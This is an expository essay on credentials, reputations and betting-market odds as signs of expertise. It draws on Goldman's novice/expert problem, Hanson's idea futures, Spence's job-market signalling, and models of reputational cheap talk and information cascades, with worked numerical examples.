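# Credentials, reputations and market odds as signs of being right, and where they go wrong

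## Why people judge correctness by visible signs

People learn most of what they believe about medicine, law or the climate from others, and they could not check most of it themselves. They rely instead on signs they can read, such as a diploma, a speaker's standing among colleagues or, more recently, the price on a betting market. Economists study how these signs convey information to people who lack it, and philosophers ask whether anyone is justified in relying on them. Both start from the fact that the signs are sometimes misleading.

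### The layman's problem

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether one man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gave the puzzle its modern form by asking which of two disagreeing experts a novice should believe. Goldman's novice has no opinions of his own in the field, or none he trusts enough to use, and no time to become an expert himself.

The philosopher John Hardwig had held that a layman's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman's answer is that a novice can lack an expert's reasons for a conclusion and still have reasons of his own for thinking that one expert is better placed than the other. He lists five places to find them:

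1. the arguments that the two experts offer;
2. agreement from other experts;
3. appraisals by "meta-experts" (people competent to judge experts), including degrees and licences;
4. evidence of the experts' interests and biases;
5. the experts' track records.

The *target quality* is what the observer wants to know, which is whether a person is competent or a claim is correct. For example, a patient wants to know whether a surgeon can do a particular operation. A *proxy* is something visible, such as the surgeon's certificate, that the observer uses in place of the target quality because the two are correlated.

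A listener can do without proxies only if he can assess the arguments himself, by seeing that the premises are true and that they support the conclusion. Usually he can't, because the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a layman can't tell whether they are true. He can still watch how the debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, that is some indication of who knows more. But this is another proxy, and an unreliable one, since practised debaters and well-coached witnesses also answer quickly and smoothly.

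The other four sources are all proxies, though track records come closest to direct evidence of being right. Goldman's example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. Only a specialist can judge that statement today, but anyone there on the day can check it by looking up. A layman who sees someone repeatedly get such things right can conclude that the person has knowledge he lacks, without acquiring any of it. Goldman thinks this may be the novice's best evidence. It can also support other signs, because when proven experts train and certify people, their track records are some evidence that those people are competent too. But a record of past answers is still a proxy for the answer to today's question, and jurors can hardly leave the courtroom to compile one.

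Evidence of bias makes the other signs count for less. Goldman cites research on cancer drugs in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. The gap is large enough to make a reader wary, but it doesn't show who was wrong, and companies may also fund the more promising drugs.

Agreement among experts is the most tempting sign and the one Goldman treats most carefully. Suppose a listener learns that expert X believes a claim H. How far this should move him depends on the ratio

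P(X believes H | H is true) / P(X believes H | H is false).

When he learns that a second expert, Y, believes it as well, he multiplies by a further factor:

P(Y believes H | X believes H, H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, H is false).

If X endorses true claims of this sort 80% of the time and false ones 20% of the time, his endorsement multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 4, and a listener who began at even odds moves to 80%. The endorsement of an independent Y with the same abilities multiplies the odds by 4 again, which takes the listener to about 94%. But if Y is a disciple who believes whatever X believes, the second factor is 1 and the listener should stay at 80%, whether X has one disciple or ten thousand. The factor is still 1 if Y follows X only 40% of the time, as long as he does so equally often when X is right and when X is wrong.

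David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that the principle behind this result is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. The algebra is sound for a follower who copies beliefs whether they are true or false, but it doesn't show how many real experts are like that, and a novice would struggle to find out.

Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, makes that last worry central to a broader attack on Goldman's list. He goes through the list and argues that in any lasting dispute, a novice needs expertise to apply it. Climate contrarians, for example, say the scientific consensus is groupthink. To answer them, a novice would have to know how much scientists in that field ought to defer to one another, which only insiders know. Both sides can also cite credentials: the campaign against climate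 science could point to Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, and opponents of COVID vaccines advertise the credentials of Robert Malone, who calls himself the inventor of mRNA technology. Levy accepts that people use these signs, but he thinks they use them to extend trust from sources they already believe to new ones, so the signs help people who already trust reliable sources and do little for anyone else.

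This seems right about the cases Levy picks, but those cases are not a fair sample. When the signs all point one way, people tend to stop arguing, and few write papers about the question. Visible signs could therefore work well for choosing a mechanic and still fail completely in a dispute over lockdowns.

### Three families of signs

Credentials, reputations and market odds differ in who issues them, who pays and how they go wrong.

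A *credential* is a certificate, degree, licence or title that an institution grants after a test or a course. Most of the fees and years of work fall on the holder, and economists think this burden may be part of what makes the credential informative. As Goldman points out, the certifiers attest that the candidate has mastered the methods they consider fundamental and knows, or at least believes, what they take to be the basic facts. A credential can therefore mislead because the test was lax, because its holder has strayed into another field, or because the whole discipline is mistaken, in which case the most faithful student gets the best marks. Goldman mentions the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the expertise of mental health professionals was very much in doubt despite their credentials.

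A *reputation* is what a community believes about someone's quality, including recorded forms of that belief such as citations, ratings and votes. No official body issues it. Checking a reputation takes little effort, but forming an honest judgment of someone takes time, and sharing a harsh one can make enemies. Goldman distinguishes actual experts from "reputational" experts, who are widely believed to be experts whether or not they are. Reputation and expertise diverge when people copy each other's opinions or keep quiet, or when everyone in a field shares a bias.

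*Market odds* are the price of a contract that pays 1 dollar if a claim comes true, read as a probability. Traders set the odds and lose money when they are wrong, while anyone can read the odds for free. The odds are unreliable when few people trade, when correcting a wrong price costs more than it earns, or when the question is too vague for people to agree on the outcome.

Three more terms apply to all of these signs. *Friction* is anything that makes it harder or more expensive to obtain a sign, report an opinion or correct a price, such as a junior researcher's fear of criticising the person who reviews her grant. *Community size* is the number of people who produce, judge or trade on a sign. It is small in a specialty where a dozen people referee all of one another's papers. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. In a calibrated market, 70% of the claims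 priced at 70 cents come true.

### Hanson's complaint and his remedy

Goldman's novice relies on the signs already available, but it is also possible to build a better one. In *Could Gambling Save Science*, Robin Hanson (1990) proposed doing this with bets, because he thought the way universities work made academic reputation a bad sign of who is right. Academic institutions, he wrote, "reward being popular, rather than being right".

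Publications, grants and tenure depend on what other insiders think of a piece of work now, and hardly at all on whether it later proves correct. The anonymous reviewers risk nothing of their own. It therefore makes career sense to follow the fashion that insiders set, praise them, and avoid subjects that fall between established fields. A dissenter who is later proved right earns some respect, but that is little comfort after failing to get tenure. Hanson exempted only the most experimental fields, where feedback is quick enough for disliked people who are usually right to get credit. His argument is about incentives, and he offered no measurement of how often popular work turns out to be wrong.

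Hanson then asked what a fair reward would look like. A researcher should gain little from repeating what everyone believes and more from a surprising claim that holds up. She should also lose something when she is wrong, since otherwise her best strategy would be to endorse everything. A bet already works this way. Hanson notes that around 1651, chemical physicians whom the medical schools had shut out challenged the established doctors to a bet with 300 florins at stake. They would divide 200 or 500 poor patients by lot, each side would treat half, and they would count the funerals.

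Hanson's version, "idea futures", replaces the wager between two people with a market. A bank sells a pair of coupons for $10. One pays $10 if it rains on Monday, and the other pays $10 if it doesn't. The bank runs no risk, and the buyer can sell whichever coupon he doesn't want. If the rain coupon trades at $3.20, the traders' consensus is a 32% chance of rain. The same method could be applied to a scientific claim, with judges appointed in advance. Newspapers could print the price, giving the public a running estimate set by traders rather than a committee.

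Hanson's main example is continental drift, a theory the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener published in 1915. By Hanson's account, Wegener's contemporaries thought it impossible, and he died an intellectual outcast in 1930, some thirty years before scientists began to take it seriously. Hanson suspects that some of Wegener's peers found the idea plausible but kept quiet to protect their careers.

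In a betting market, Wegener could open a contract on his theory, to be judged by a body of geologists in a century, and offer a token bet at 1-to-4 odds, staking 1 to win 4. The bet breaks even when 4p = 1 − p, or p = 1/5, so by offering it he publicly puts his chances at 20% or better. If his opponents let the offer stand, the going estimate for drift is 20%, and a one-in-five chance that the continents move is obviously worth some research money. To bring the price closer to "impossible", they have to bet against him, because silence and ridicule don't change it. A geologist who sincerely thinks the chance is 1% expects to gain 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 4 = 0.95 for every 4 he stakes, so by his own estimate he gives up a profit if he declines.

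If Wegener then buys more, his opponents must think again before they push back, and colleagues who privately agree with him can buy anonymously. As evidence comes in, the price rises, and Wegener or his children can sell at a profit long before any judge rules.

It is a good story, with two weaknesses. First, Hanson chose Wegener knowing how things turned out, and a market would be equally open to cranks, who Hanson expected would end up subsidising the more level-headed traders. Second, the yearly return is small. The geologist's expected gain of 0.95 on a stake of 4, spread over a hundred years, comes to about 0.2% a year. Hanson wanted stakes held in shares or a mutual fund, so this would come on top of an ordinary return, and a trader can always sell early. It is still a weak incentive, and he conceded that traders with good information might leave such markets for better opportunities.

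*Prediction Markets for Science* (2015), a post on the statistics blog Simply Statistics, raised a more basic objection. It argued that the only real way to learn whether a hypothesis is true is to run an experiment, and few bettors will have run one, so they contribute opinion. Hanson had already answered this with another scenario. A laboratory spends $300,000 measuring the mass of the neutrino while the market gives a 4% chance that the mass exceeds a certain value. Its result puts the chance at 0.1% at most. The laboratory quietly bets against the high mass, publishes, and makes $400,000 as the price falls, which pays for the experiment.

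Somebody has to supply the $400,000, though, and curious amateurs may not. The journal *Social Epistemology* published a version of the paper, *Could gambling save science?* (1995), along with comments from critics. In *Reply to Comments on Could Gambling Save Science?*, Hanson (1995) explained that a patron would fund an automatic trader, always ready to buy or sell, whose losses would amount to a prize for whoever first brought relevant information. He was confident that such prizes would sometimes draw out research, but he called it an open question whether they would do so more cheaply than ordinary grants.

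Researchers eventually tried a modest version of Hanson's idea. According to the economics blog Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2015), a conversation about a "cute, but unlikely to be true" psychology finding led the economist Anna Dreber to Hanson's paper, and economists in Stockholm then opened a market on which psychology studies would fail to replicate. After a later market on 21 social-science studies, the blog's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2018) declared that the answer to the question in Hanson's title was yes. That conclusion is premature, because a replication has a fixed procedure and an obtainable result, and Wegener's theory had neither.

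### What the evidence has to answer

Calibration is the natural test of how closely market odds track the quality they are meant to indicate. Testing credentials and reputations requires an independent measure of quality, such as patients' survival or whether a claim later held up. Levy's argument complicates this, because a sign can be reliable on average but unreliable in the disputes where people most want help.

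Effort and community size can each weaken or strengthen the link between a visible sign and being right. The effort a degree demands may make it informative, but the effort of correcting a market price leaves errors in place. A large community has more people who might notice a mistake, but also more who might copy it.

Relying on a sign may also change how reliable it is. Alice Huang, in *Track Records*, tested this in a computer simulation using track records, the sign that Goldman rated highest. Simulated scientists of varying competence estimate the bias of a coin from their own tosses, and everyone can see everyone else's past predictions, correctly scored. In one version, they use the scores only to rate each other. In the other, they also blend the top scorers' opinions into their own. Blending made the community less accurate overall and made a scientist's standing a poorer guide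 to who was right, even though every track record was public and correct. Huang attributes this to the group settling too early on the opinions of a few individuals. The simulation can't show how often real scientists do this.

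## Theory: when a credential reveals ability

A diploma could be a good sign of competence because the course taught its holder something. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, showed that it could be just as good a sign if the course taught nothing, provided that competent people find it easier to complete. Economists call this *signalling*, which means revealing one's quality by doing something demanding that is easier for people of higher quality.

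Michael Spence's example is hiring. An employer can't see how productive an applicant will be and may not find out for some time, because jobs take time to learn and contracts can tie both sides to their terms. Applicants also have a reason to exaggerate their abilities. People who deal with each other for years have a reason to be truthful because they have reputations to protect. Job seekers enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, so in Spence's account the money and effort a signal requires take its place.

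### Spence's numbers

Suppose a less able worker produces 1 and an able worker produces 2. An amount y of schooling costs the less able worker y and the able worker only y/2, counting money, time and the unpleasantness of studying. Schooling doesn't change what either of them produces. Employers believe that anyone with at least an amount y\* of schooling is able, so they pay those people 2 and everyone else 1.

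Nobody will then choose any amount of schooling except 0 or y\*. A smaller amount costs something and leaves the wage at 1, while a larger amount costs more and leaves the wage at 2. Each worker therefore compares two options:

- A less able worker gets 1 without schooling and 2 − y\* with it. He stays out if 1 > 2 − y\*, which means y\* > 1.
- An able worker gets 1 without schooling and 2 − y\*/2 with it. He enrols if 2 − y\*/2 > 1, which means y\* < 2.

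The credential separates the two types only if y\* lies between 1 and 2. At y\* = 1.5, for example, an able worker ends up with 1.25 and enrols, but a less able worker would end up with 0.5 and is better off not enrolling. Employers then find that workers with the credential produce 2 and those without it produce 1, as they expected. Spence defines an equilibrium as a set of beliefs that leads to wages and schooling choices that confirm those beliefs. In this *separating* outcome, the credential is a perfect sign of ability, although its holders learned nothing.

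Now lower the less able worker's cost to y/2, so that schooling is equally hard for everyone. He stays out only if 1 > 2 − y\*/2, or y\* > 2, and the able worker still enrols only if y\* < 2. No value of y\* satisfies both conditions. Below 2 everyone enrols and above 2 nobody does. At exactly 2 neither type has a reason to prefer one option to the other. More generally, if a unit of schooling costs the less able worker a₁ and the able worker a₂, separation requires

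1/a₁ < y\* < 1/a₂,

and this range shrinks to nothing as the two costs come together.

Friction therefore makes the credential informative here only because it is greater for less able people. Completing a course that is equally gruelling for everyone reveals nothing about ability. A signal can also stop working because it has become equally easy for everyone to send, which is the worry about job applications that machines can write with little effort from the applicant.

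A credential can fail to reveal ability even when schooling costs able workers less. In one of Spence's examples, schooling comes only in blocks of one or three units. One unit is too little to deter less able workers, and three units would cost an able worker 1.5 for a raise of 1, so neither requirement separates the two groups.

Spence also points out that how hard a signal is to earn may depend on one kind of ability and not another, so the same certificate can be informative for some jobs and useless for others. This helps explain why credentials mislead when their holders stray into other fields. Someone who found a physics doctorate easy is probably good at physics, but that is weak evidence that he understands vaccines.

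### Requirements that reveal nothing

The same model also has *pooling* outcomes, in which both types make the same choice and the credential gives no information about ability. If employers could not tell the types apart, they would pay everyone the average product, 2 − q, where q is the share of less able workers. This wage is 1.5 when the two types are equally common.

Suppose employers assume anyone without the credential is less able, and pay them 1. They expect people with the credential to be the usual mix of able and less able workers, and pay them 1.5. A less able worker gains by enrolling if 1.5 − y\* > 1, which holds for any requirement y\* below 0.5. An able worker gains even more, because meeting the requirement costs him half as much. Everyone therefore enrols, and employers find that credential holders are average, as they expected. Since they never meet anyone without the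 credential, they never learn that such people would be average too.

Spence concludes that there can be "stable prerequisites for jobs that convey no information". This can happen even when schooling is equally hard for more and less able workers, as long as the requirement is low enough to be worth meeting. A job advertisement that requires a degree would look the same whether the degree sorted people by ability perfectly or not at all.

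In the opposite case, nobody studies. Employers pay 1.5 to people without the credential and would pay 2 to anyone who had it, but the requirement is so high that even able workers don't try to meet it. With equal numbers of the two types, this happens when y\* is above 1. Employers keep their belief about credential holders because nobody earns the credential, so the belief is never tested.

A credential that sorts workers perfectly can still leave all of them worse off. If half the workers are less able, everyone would get 1.5 without the credential. With it, the less able get 1, and the able get less than 1.5 after paying for their schooling. Able workers can come out ahead only if they are a minority. Raising y\* from 1.1 to 1.9 costs each able worker another 0.4 without making the sorting more accurate. Spence accepts that putting the right people in the right jobs has value, which the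 example leaves out, but a higher requirement doesn't add to that value.

He also shows how two groups with identical abilities and costs can face different requirements. Suppose employers expect able men to have 1.1 units of schooling and able women to have 1.9. Both expectations are confirmed, because both numbers lie between 1 and 2. After costs, able men have 1.45 left and able women have 1.05. Within each group, the credential identifies ability perfectly. But an outsider who judged ability by schooling alone would wrongly rank the able women above the able men, and one who judged it by what people had left after costs would make the opposite mistake.

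### When people differ in how well they can game the measure

In Spence's example, only ability makes schooling easier. Real students also differ in whether their parents can afford a tutor and in how much they know about the way examiners award marks. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) therefore studies people who differ in two respects. A person's *natural action* is what she would do if she weren't trying to impress anyone, such as the test score she would get from ordinary study. Her *gaming ability* determines how easily she can raise it. A high score may come from either, and as the stakes rise or the score becomes easier to manipulate, the score reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

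A simplified calculation, not taken from their paper, shows why. Suppose that Anna would naturally score 70 on a test and Ben would score 60. Either can add x points at a cost of x²/(2g), where g is gaming ability, so every extra point costs more than the last. If each point is worth r, a student keeps adding points until the cost of the next one, x/g, equals r. That gives x = rg, and the final score is

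score = natural score + r × gaming ability.

Anna's gaming ability is 5, and Ben's is 20 because he has a good coach. When nothing depends on the test, Anna scores 70 and Ben scores 60. When a point is worth 0.5, Anna scores 72.5 and Ben scores 70. When a point is worth 1, Anna scores 75 and Ben scores 80, so Ben ranks above Anna even though neither student's natural score has changed.

The same thing happens in a large group. Suppose natural quality and gaming ability are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. The scores then have a variance of 1 + r², with 1 coming from quality and r² from gaming. Quality accounts for all of the variance when r is 0, half when r is 1 and a fifth when r is 2.

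Observers who understand this will discount high scores, which makes gaming less rewarding. If observers use the best straight-line estimate, they treat an extra point on the test as 1/(1 + r²) of a point of quality. Let k be what a student gains when observers raise their estimate of her quality by one point. A point on the test is then worth r = k/(1 + r²) to her, so k = r(1 + r²).

| Gain from one point of estimated quality (k) | Gain from one point on the test (r) | Share of score differences due to quality | Share due to gaming |
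|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 2 | 20% | 80% |
| 30 | 3 | 10% | 90% |

Discounting slows the damage but doesn't stop it. When the stakes rise fifteenfold, gaming only triples, but that still cuts the share due to quality from a half to a tenth.

Frankel and Kartik also conclude that showing people's actions to more observers can leave the existing observers worse informed. In the calculation above, a single audience that offers stakes of 2 sees scores that are half quality. If four similar audiences start using the same test, the stakes rise to 10 and quality's share falls to a fifth for all five. Credit scoring is one application they discuss. A bank might find credit scores less useful once landlords and employers began to check them too. This is one mechanism behind Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its link to the target once people select on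 it or aim at it.

The calculation assumes that the ability to game a test is unrelated to quality, which is too pessimistic for some tests. A medical student who can memorise a textbook in a month has a talent that may be useful on the ward. If the people who game a test most easily are also the most competent, the situation is closer to the one in Spence's model. In both models, the sign's value as evidence depends on why some people find it easy to produce.

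### Whether schooling makes the skill or only reveals it

The main rival to signalling is the *human-capital* account, on which schooling produces the skill that employers pay for. A patient choosing a surgeon may not care which account is right, because the degree is a good sign whether medical school trained its graduates well or picked out people who were already gifted. The difference matters when the course changes. Suppose a school keeps its teaching but drops its demanding examinations. Many graduates will still be competent if the teaching was what made them so, but the degree will soon mean little if it was a good sign only because the examinations kept weaker candidates out.

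Graetz (2017), in *Human Capital, Signaling, and Employer Learning*, notes that on the human-capital account governments should remove whatever stops people from getting the education they want, while on the pure signalling account education may be socially harmful. The two accounts can be combined, and Spence allowed that schooling might be productive as well as a signal.

Ordinary wage data can't show which account is right, because under both, people with more education earn more and do better on measures of skill such as IQ tests. In a later chapter on signalling, Spence still listed the size of its effects in education, "if any", as a question for empirical work.

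The "sheepskin effect" is the jump in earnings that comes with finishing a degree, as opposed to completing one more year of study. Most researchers take it as evidence of signalling, according to *Martorell and Clark's "The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma"*, a post on the economics blog Bet On It. The post acknowledges that an education may instead be of little use until it is finished. Graetz mentions another possibility, that students find out along the way how much they stand to gain from education, and those with little to gain drop out. Graduates would then earn more than dropouts even if nobody looked at the diploma.

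In *The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma*, Clark and Martorell (2014) compared students who scored just above and just below the pass mark on the exit exams that some American states require for a high-school diploma. These students should be about equally capable, since a lucky guess could have put any of them on the other side, but only those who passed have the diploma. The diploma itself is "essentially a piece of paper" that can't make anyone more productive, so Clark and Martorell reasoned that any gap in earnings at the pass mark must be due to its value as a signal.

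They found little evidence of a gap. In the working paper that preceded the article, Martorell and Clark (2010) used data from Florida and Texas to rule out effects larger than 8% in either state, and larger than 5 or 6% with the two combined. They could not rule out an effect of a few per cent.

Graetz argues that this method can't decide between the two accounts whatever it finds. In his model a worker's output is

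output = a × knowledge + b × talent,

and talented people find it cheaper to acquire knowledge. If b is 0, schooling produces all the skill, and if a is 0, it produces none. In both cases talented students study more and pass more often, so diploma holders are more productive on average and employers who can't see the exam scores pay them more.

Suppose that workers learned all their skills at school, and that diploma holders produce 12 an hour on average while everyone else produces 8. Students close to the pass mark produce 10, whether they pass or fail. Employers see only the diploma, so they pay 12 to those who just passed and 8 to those who just failed. A researcher who compares these two groups finds a pay gap of 4 between equally capable people and attributes it to signalling, even though schooling produced all of their skill. Graetz admits that he and a co-author made this mistake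 in the first version of a paper on British degree results.

He is right about what a positive result would mean, and his argument also changes how to read Clark and Martorell's actual result. The comparison measures how much employers learn from the diploma. A gap of about zero means either that employers already know what they need to know about applicants or, as Graetz thinks more likely, that the diploma carries no useful information. A stranger who can't interview applicants or ask about past jobs, as employers can, might still learn something from a diploma that tells employers little. The result for a school-leaving exam also may not apply to a very different credential, such as a surgeon's licence.

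Passing an exam can also change what people do next. In *Returns to Education Quality for Low-Skilled Students*, Canaan and Mouganie (2016) found that French students who just passed the school-leaving exam at the first attempt earned 12.5% more at ages 27 to 29 than those who just failed. But those who passed also went on to institutions with better peers and were more likely to study science and technical subjects, which could account for the higher pay without any signalling. *On the Threshold*, a study of American exit exams, reports that just passing raised the chance of completing a four-year degree by 2.1 percentage points for higher-income students near the pass mark, only 13% of whom graduate. Better education after passing would usually raise earnings, so an earnings gap between those who just pass and those who just fail is hard to interpret, but better education is a poor explanation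 for finding no gap.

A more direct test is whether schooling improves skills. Graetz cites work by Carlsson and colleagues on Swedish men who took cognitive tests for military service on dates that varied for reasons outside their control. Ten more days of school raised their scores by 1% of a standard deviation, while ten more days outside school made almost no difference. At that rate, a 180-day school year would raise scores by 18% of a standard deviation. This is hard to reconcile with pure signalling, although the tests measured cognitive skills, not output at work.

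Some evidence, however, supports the signalling account. The economist Kelly Bedard worked out what that account implies when universities admit more people. Some able students who would have stopped after high school go on to university, so employers think less of those who stop there. A high-school diploma is then no longer worth the trouble for some weaker students, and more of them drop out. The pure human-capital account gives no reason to expect this rise in dropouts, and Bedard found suggestive evidence of it in American data.

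Neither extreme looks right, then, and the remaining disagreement is about how much of the return to schooling comes from signalling. Graetz reports an estimate by Fabian Lange, who found that employers' errors about workers' productivity fall by half within three years. A worker who used a degree to look better than he was would therefore have only a few years to recover its cost before his pay matched his productivity. Lange put signalling's share of the return at less than 15%, under assumptions he considered reasonable. Studies of honours degrees fit this picture. Khoo and Ost, for example, found that Latin honours raised American graduates' wages for two years after graduation but not in the third.

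Marginal Revolution's *Marginal Returns to Public Universities* (2025) makes a similar argument from a study of students on the margin of attending public universities. It treats lasting earnings gains as evidence against signalling, which might raise a graduate's first wage but not his earnings over a long period. This evidence is less decisive than it sounds because, as Graetz points out, employers may use the same information to decide whom to train as they use to set pay. A graduate who got a good first job because of his degree could become more productive through that job, so his higher earnings would last even though they began with a signal.

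Lange's figure also depends on employers watching people work for years. A patient who will meet a surgeon only once cannot correct a first impression this way, and has to rely much more on the certificate.

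## Theory: how reputation and group size distort what people say

A patient who can't watch a surgeon operate can ask other doctors about her. Their opinions make up much of her reputation, which is a good sign of her skill only if the doctors say what they know and didn't simply learn it from one another. Economists have shown that both conditions can fail even when everyone is well informed and reasons correctly.

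### Advisers who hide what they know

Suppose a client wants to know whether A or B is true, and everyone already thinks A is 80% likely. He consults an adviser whose private information is right 70% of the time, and on this occasion it points to B. By Bayes' rule, the adviser should now put the chance of A at

0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63.

In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) asked when an adviser who cares only about seeming well informed will report honestly. Suppose she receives evidence for B, but A is still more likely. Her evidence is useful, but if she reports B she will probably look wrong.

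Their adviser has no stake in the client's decision. She makes a report, and the client later finds out the truth and revises his opinion of her. Say that half of all advisers are good and are right 90% of the time, while the other half are right only 50% of the time, which gives the average of 70%. The adviser doesn't know which kind she is. A client who takes her report at face value will think there is a 64% chance that she is good if the report proves right, and a 17% chance if it proves wrong. Before the truth comes out, she can expect the following standing:

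- If she says A: 0.63 × 64% + 0.37 × 17% = 47%.
- If she says B: 0.37 × 64% + 0.63 × 17% = 34%.

So she says A whichever way her information points, and the client learns nothing from her. A sensible client will realise this and ignore her report, and then she gains nothing from hiding her information. But if he started to believe her again, she would go back to saying A.

In this two-answer case, Ottaviani and Sørensen find that an adviser can report honestly only if the starting odds are no more extreme than her accuracy. An adviser who is right 70% of the time can report honestly when the chance of A starts between 30% and 70%. Outside that range, her report carries no information. So when most people consider a question settled, a lack of dissent is weak evidence that nobody has found anything against the accepted answer.

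One hidden report may do little harm, since A was still more likely. But if two independent advisers both had information pointing to B, the chance of A would be 42%, and a client who heard both endorse A would not know that. Consulting more advisers doesn't solve the problem. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that competition doesn't change each adviser's incentives, provided that the advisers' information is independent and they weigh their standing against rivals as they would weigh their standing alone.

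Distortion is harder to avoid in the many reports that are numbers. When an adviser's information can vary continuously and her client expects complete honesty, she almost always has a reason to depart from it. In the main examples, she shades her report towards what everyone expects, because people tend to blame an extreme forecast on bad information. Suppose everyone expects the economy to grow by 2%, an economist's data indicate 5%, and the data deserve the same weight as the general expectation. The right estimate is 3.5%. If the client expects her to report the raw data and plans to average them with the 2% himself, her best move in the standard bell-curve case is to claim that the data showed 3.5%. He then averages 3.5% with 2% and arrives at 2.75%.

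A client who recognizes this still can't work out the original number. An early draft of a companion paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen's *Professional Advice* (1999), concluded that an expert could credibly convey only the direction of her information and not its strength. In the growth example, the client could learn that the expert expects more than 2%, but not how much more.

Outsiders can't correct for this by assuming that experts' real views are always more extreme than their public ones, because advisers who know how good they are may exaggerate. Better-informed people tend to hold stronger opinions, so if clients expect advisers to state their considered estimates, an adviser can look more able by overstating hers.

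In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani had people in a laboratory report private information to evaluators who later saw the truth. The reporters were more likely to be truthful when the outcome was more uncertain, which is consistent with the theory's basic prediction, although not all the results fitted the theory.

The theory also assumes that the client eventually learns who was right, which can make reputation look more reliable than it is. The assumption is reasonable if someone says it is raining, but much less so if she says that height limits on buildings make a city worse to live in. A client who never finds out whether she was right can judge her only by his own opinion, so she does best by agreeing with him. This is close to what Hanson complained about in academic life.

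The same concern for appearances can make experts copy each other. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, used it to explain why managers might copy each other's investments and ignore what they know themselves. In their model, managers are either smart or dumb, without knowing which, and they decide one after another. If smart managers tend to receive the same information, two managers who disagree both look more likely to be dumb. A manager who copies a colleague and turns out to be wrong can hope that people will blame bad luck that would have fooled anyone.

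In a comment on Scharfstein and Stein's article, also called *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that managers can copy each other even if smart managers' mistakes don't overlap in this way. Scharfstein and Stein had thought the overlap was necessary, but it only makes the copying worse. Suppose A starts at 60% and an adviser reports information pointing to A. The chance of A rises to 78%, which is above the 70% limit for honesty. The next adviser will therefore hide any information pointing to B, even though her information is independent of her colleague's. If enough advisers speak in turn, this is certain to happen, whatever the starting odds.

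### Cascades among people with nothing to hide

People may also copy each other even when none of them cares about reputation. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) described how this produces an *information cascade*, in which people copy earlier choices and ignore what they know themselves.

Suppose doctors decide one after another whether to adopt a new treatment, which is equally likely to be good or useless. Each has private evidence that is right 70% of the time. They can see what earlier doctors chose but not why, and a doctor who can't decide tosses a coin. The treatment is in fact good.

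Ruth goes first and follows her own evidence. Sam goes next. If his evidence agrees with her choice, he does the same. If it disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and he tosses a coin. The chances are then:

- Both adopt: 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 × ½ = 0.595.
- Both reject: 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 × ½ = 0.195.
- They make different choices: 0.21.

If Ruth and Sam both adopt the treatment, Tara should adopt it too, even if her own evidence indicates that it is useless. Two adoptions are 0.595/0.195 = 3.05 times as likely if the treatment is good as if it is useless. Her evidence multiplies the odds by 0.3/0.7, which lowers them to 1.31, or a 57% chance that the treatment is good. Since she would have adopted it whatever her evidence showed, the next doctor learns nothing from her choice. He faces the same decision and makes the same choice, as does every doctor after him.

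If Ruth and Sam make different choices, their evidence cancels out and Tara starts afresh. Sooner or later a pair of doctors will agree and start a cascade, and the chance that it hasn't happened after ten doctors is about 1 in 2,400. The share of cascades that settle on the wrong answer is

0.195 / (0.595 + 0.195) = 0.247.

About a quarter of cascades are therefore wrong, however many doctors follow. A doctor acting alone would be wrong 30% of the time, so watching colleagues raises accuracy only from 70% to 75%. Someone who sees a thousand doctors using the treatment should be only about 75% sure that it works. In Goldman's terms, every doctor from Tara onwards is a follower whose endorsement adds no evidence, though none is a disciple and each has reasoned correctly.

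The exact figure depends on what undecided doctors do. If they always followed their own evidence, Sam's choice would reveal what he knew and only 16% of cascades would be wrong. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of later work, that a little overconfidence can therefore help a group. A doctor who overrates his own evidence acts on it, which passes it on to everyone else.

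A slightly better-informed leader, however, can make the profession less accurate. If Ruth's evidence is right 71% of the time, Sam should copy her even when his own evidence disagrees, and so should everyone else. The profession is then right 71% of the time instead of 75%. The survey mentions an old defence against this. In the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, judges voted in reverse order of seniority, and some courts in the US Navy still do something similar.

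The survey also describes patients waiting for a transplant who turn down good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue refused them. The 1992 article gives the example of an academic paper that two journals have rejected. A referee at a third journal who knows about the rejections has good reason to think less of the paper, although the earlier referees may have happened to make the same mistake. If she rejects it too, an outsider who counts the rejections as three independent verdicts will be too confident that the paper is bad.

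Cascades are easy to break because they rest on little evidence. A published trial that is slightly less informative than one doctor's private evidence can make the next doctor use her own evidence again. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect of occasional public information when private evidence is right 75% of the time. Without any public information, the 1,000th person is in a correct cascade 81% of the time. This rises to 86% with an average of one public release per thousand people, and to 98% with ten. A long-standing consensus may therefore be flimsy, but a community that keeps publishing new evidence has a good chance of correcting it if it is wrong.

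The result also depends on people having only a few options. If each doctor announced a probability instead of adopting or rejecting the treatment, even a small change in her evidence would usually change her announcement, so later doctors could work out what she knew. Cascades of this kind generally disappear when people can choose from a continuous range. Votes and yes-or-no recommendations lose much more information than a carefully stated estimate does.

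To an observer, cascades look like the copying that concern for reputation produces, and in the simplest cases both theories predict the same choices. But the two kinds of copying need different remedies. If a colleague asked, Tara would willingly say that her own evidence was unfavourable, whereas an adviser protecting her reputation would have a reason to deny it.

### What a larger group adds

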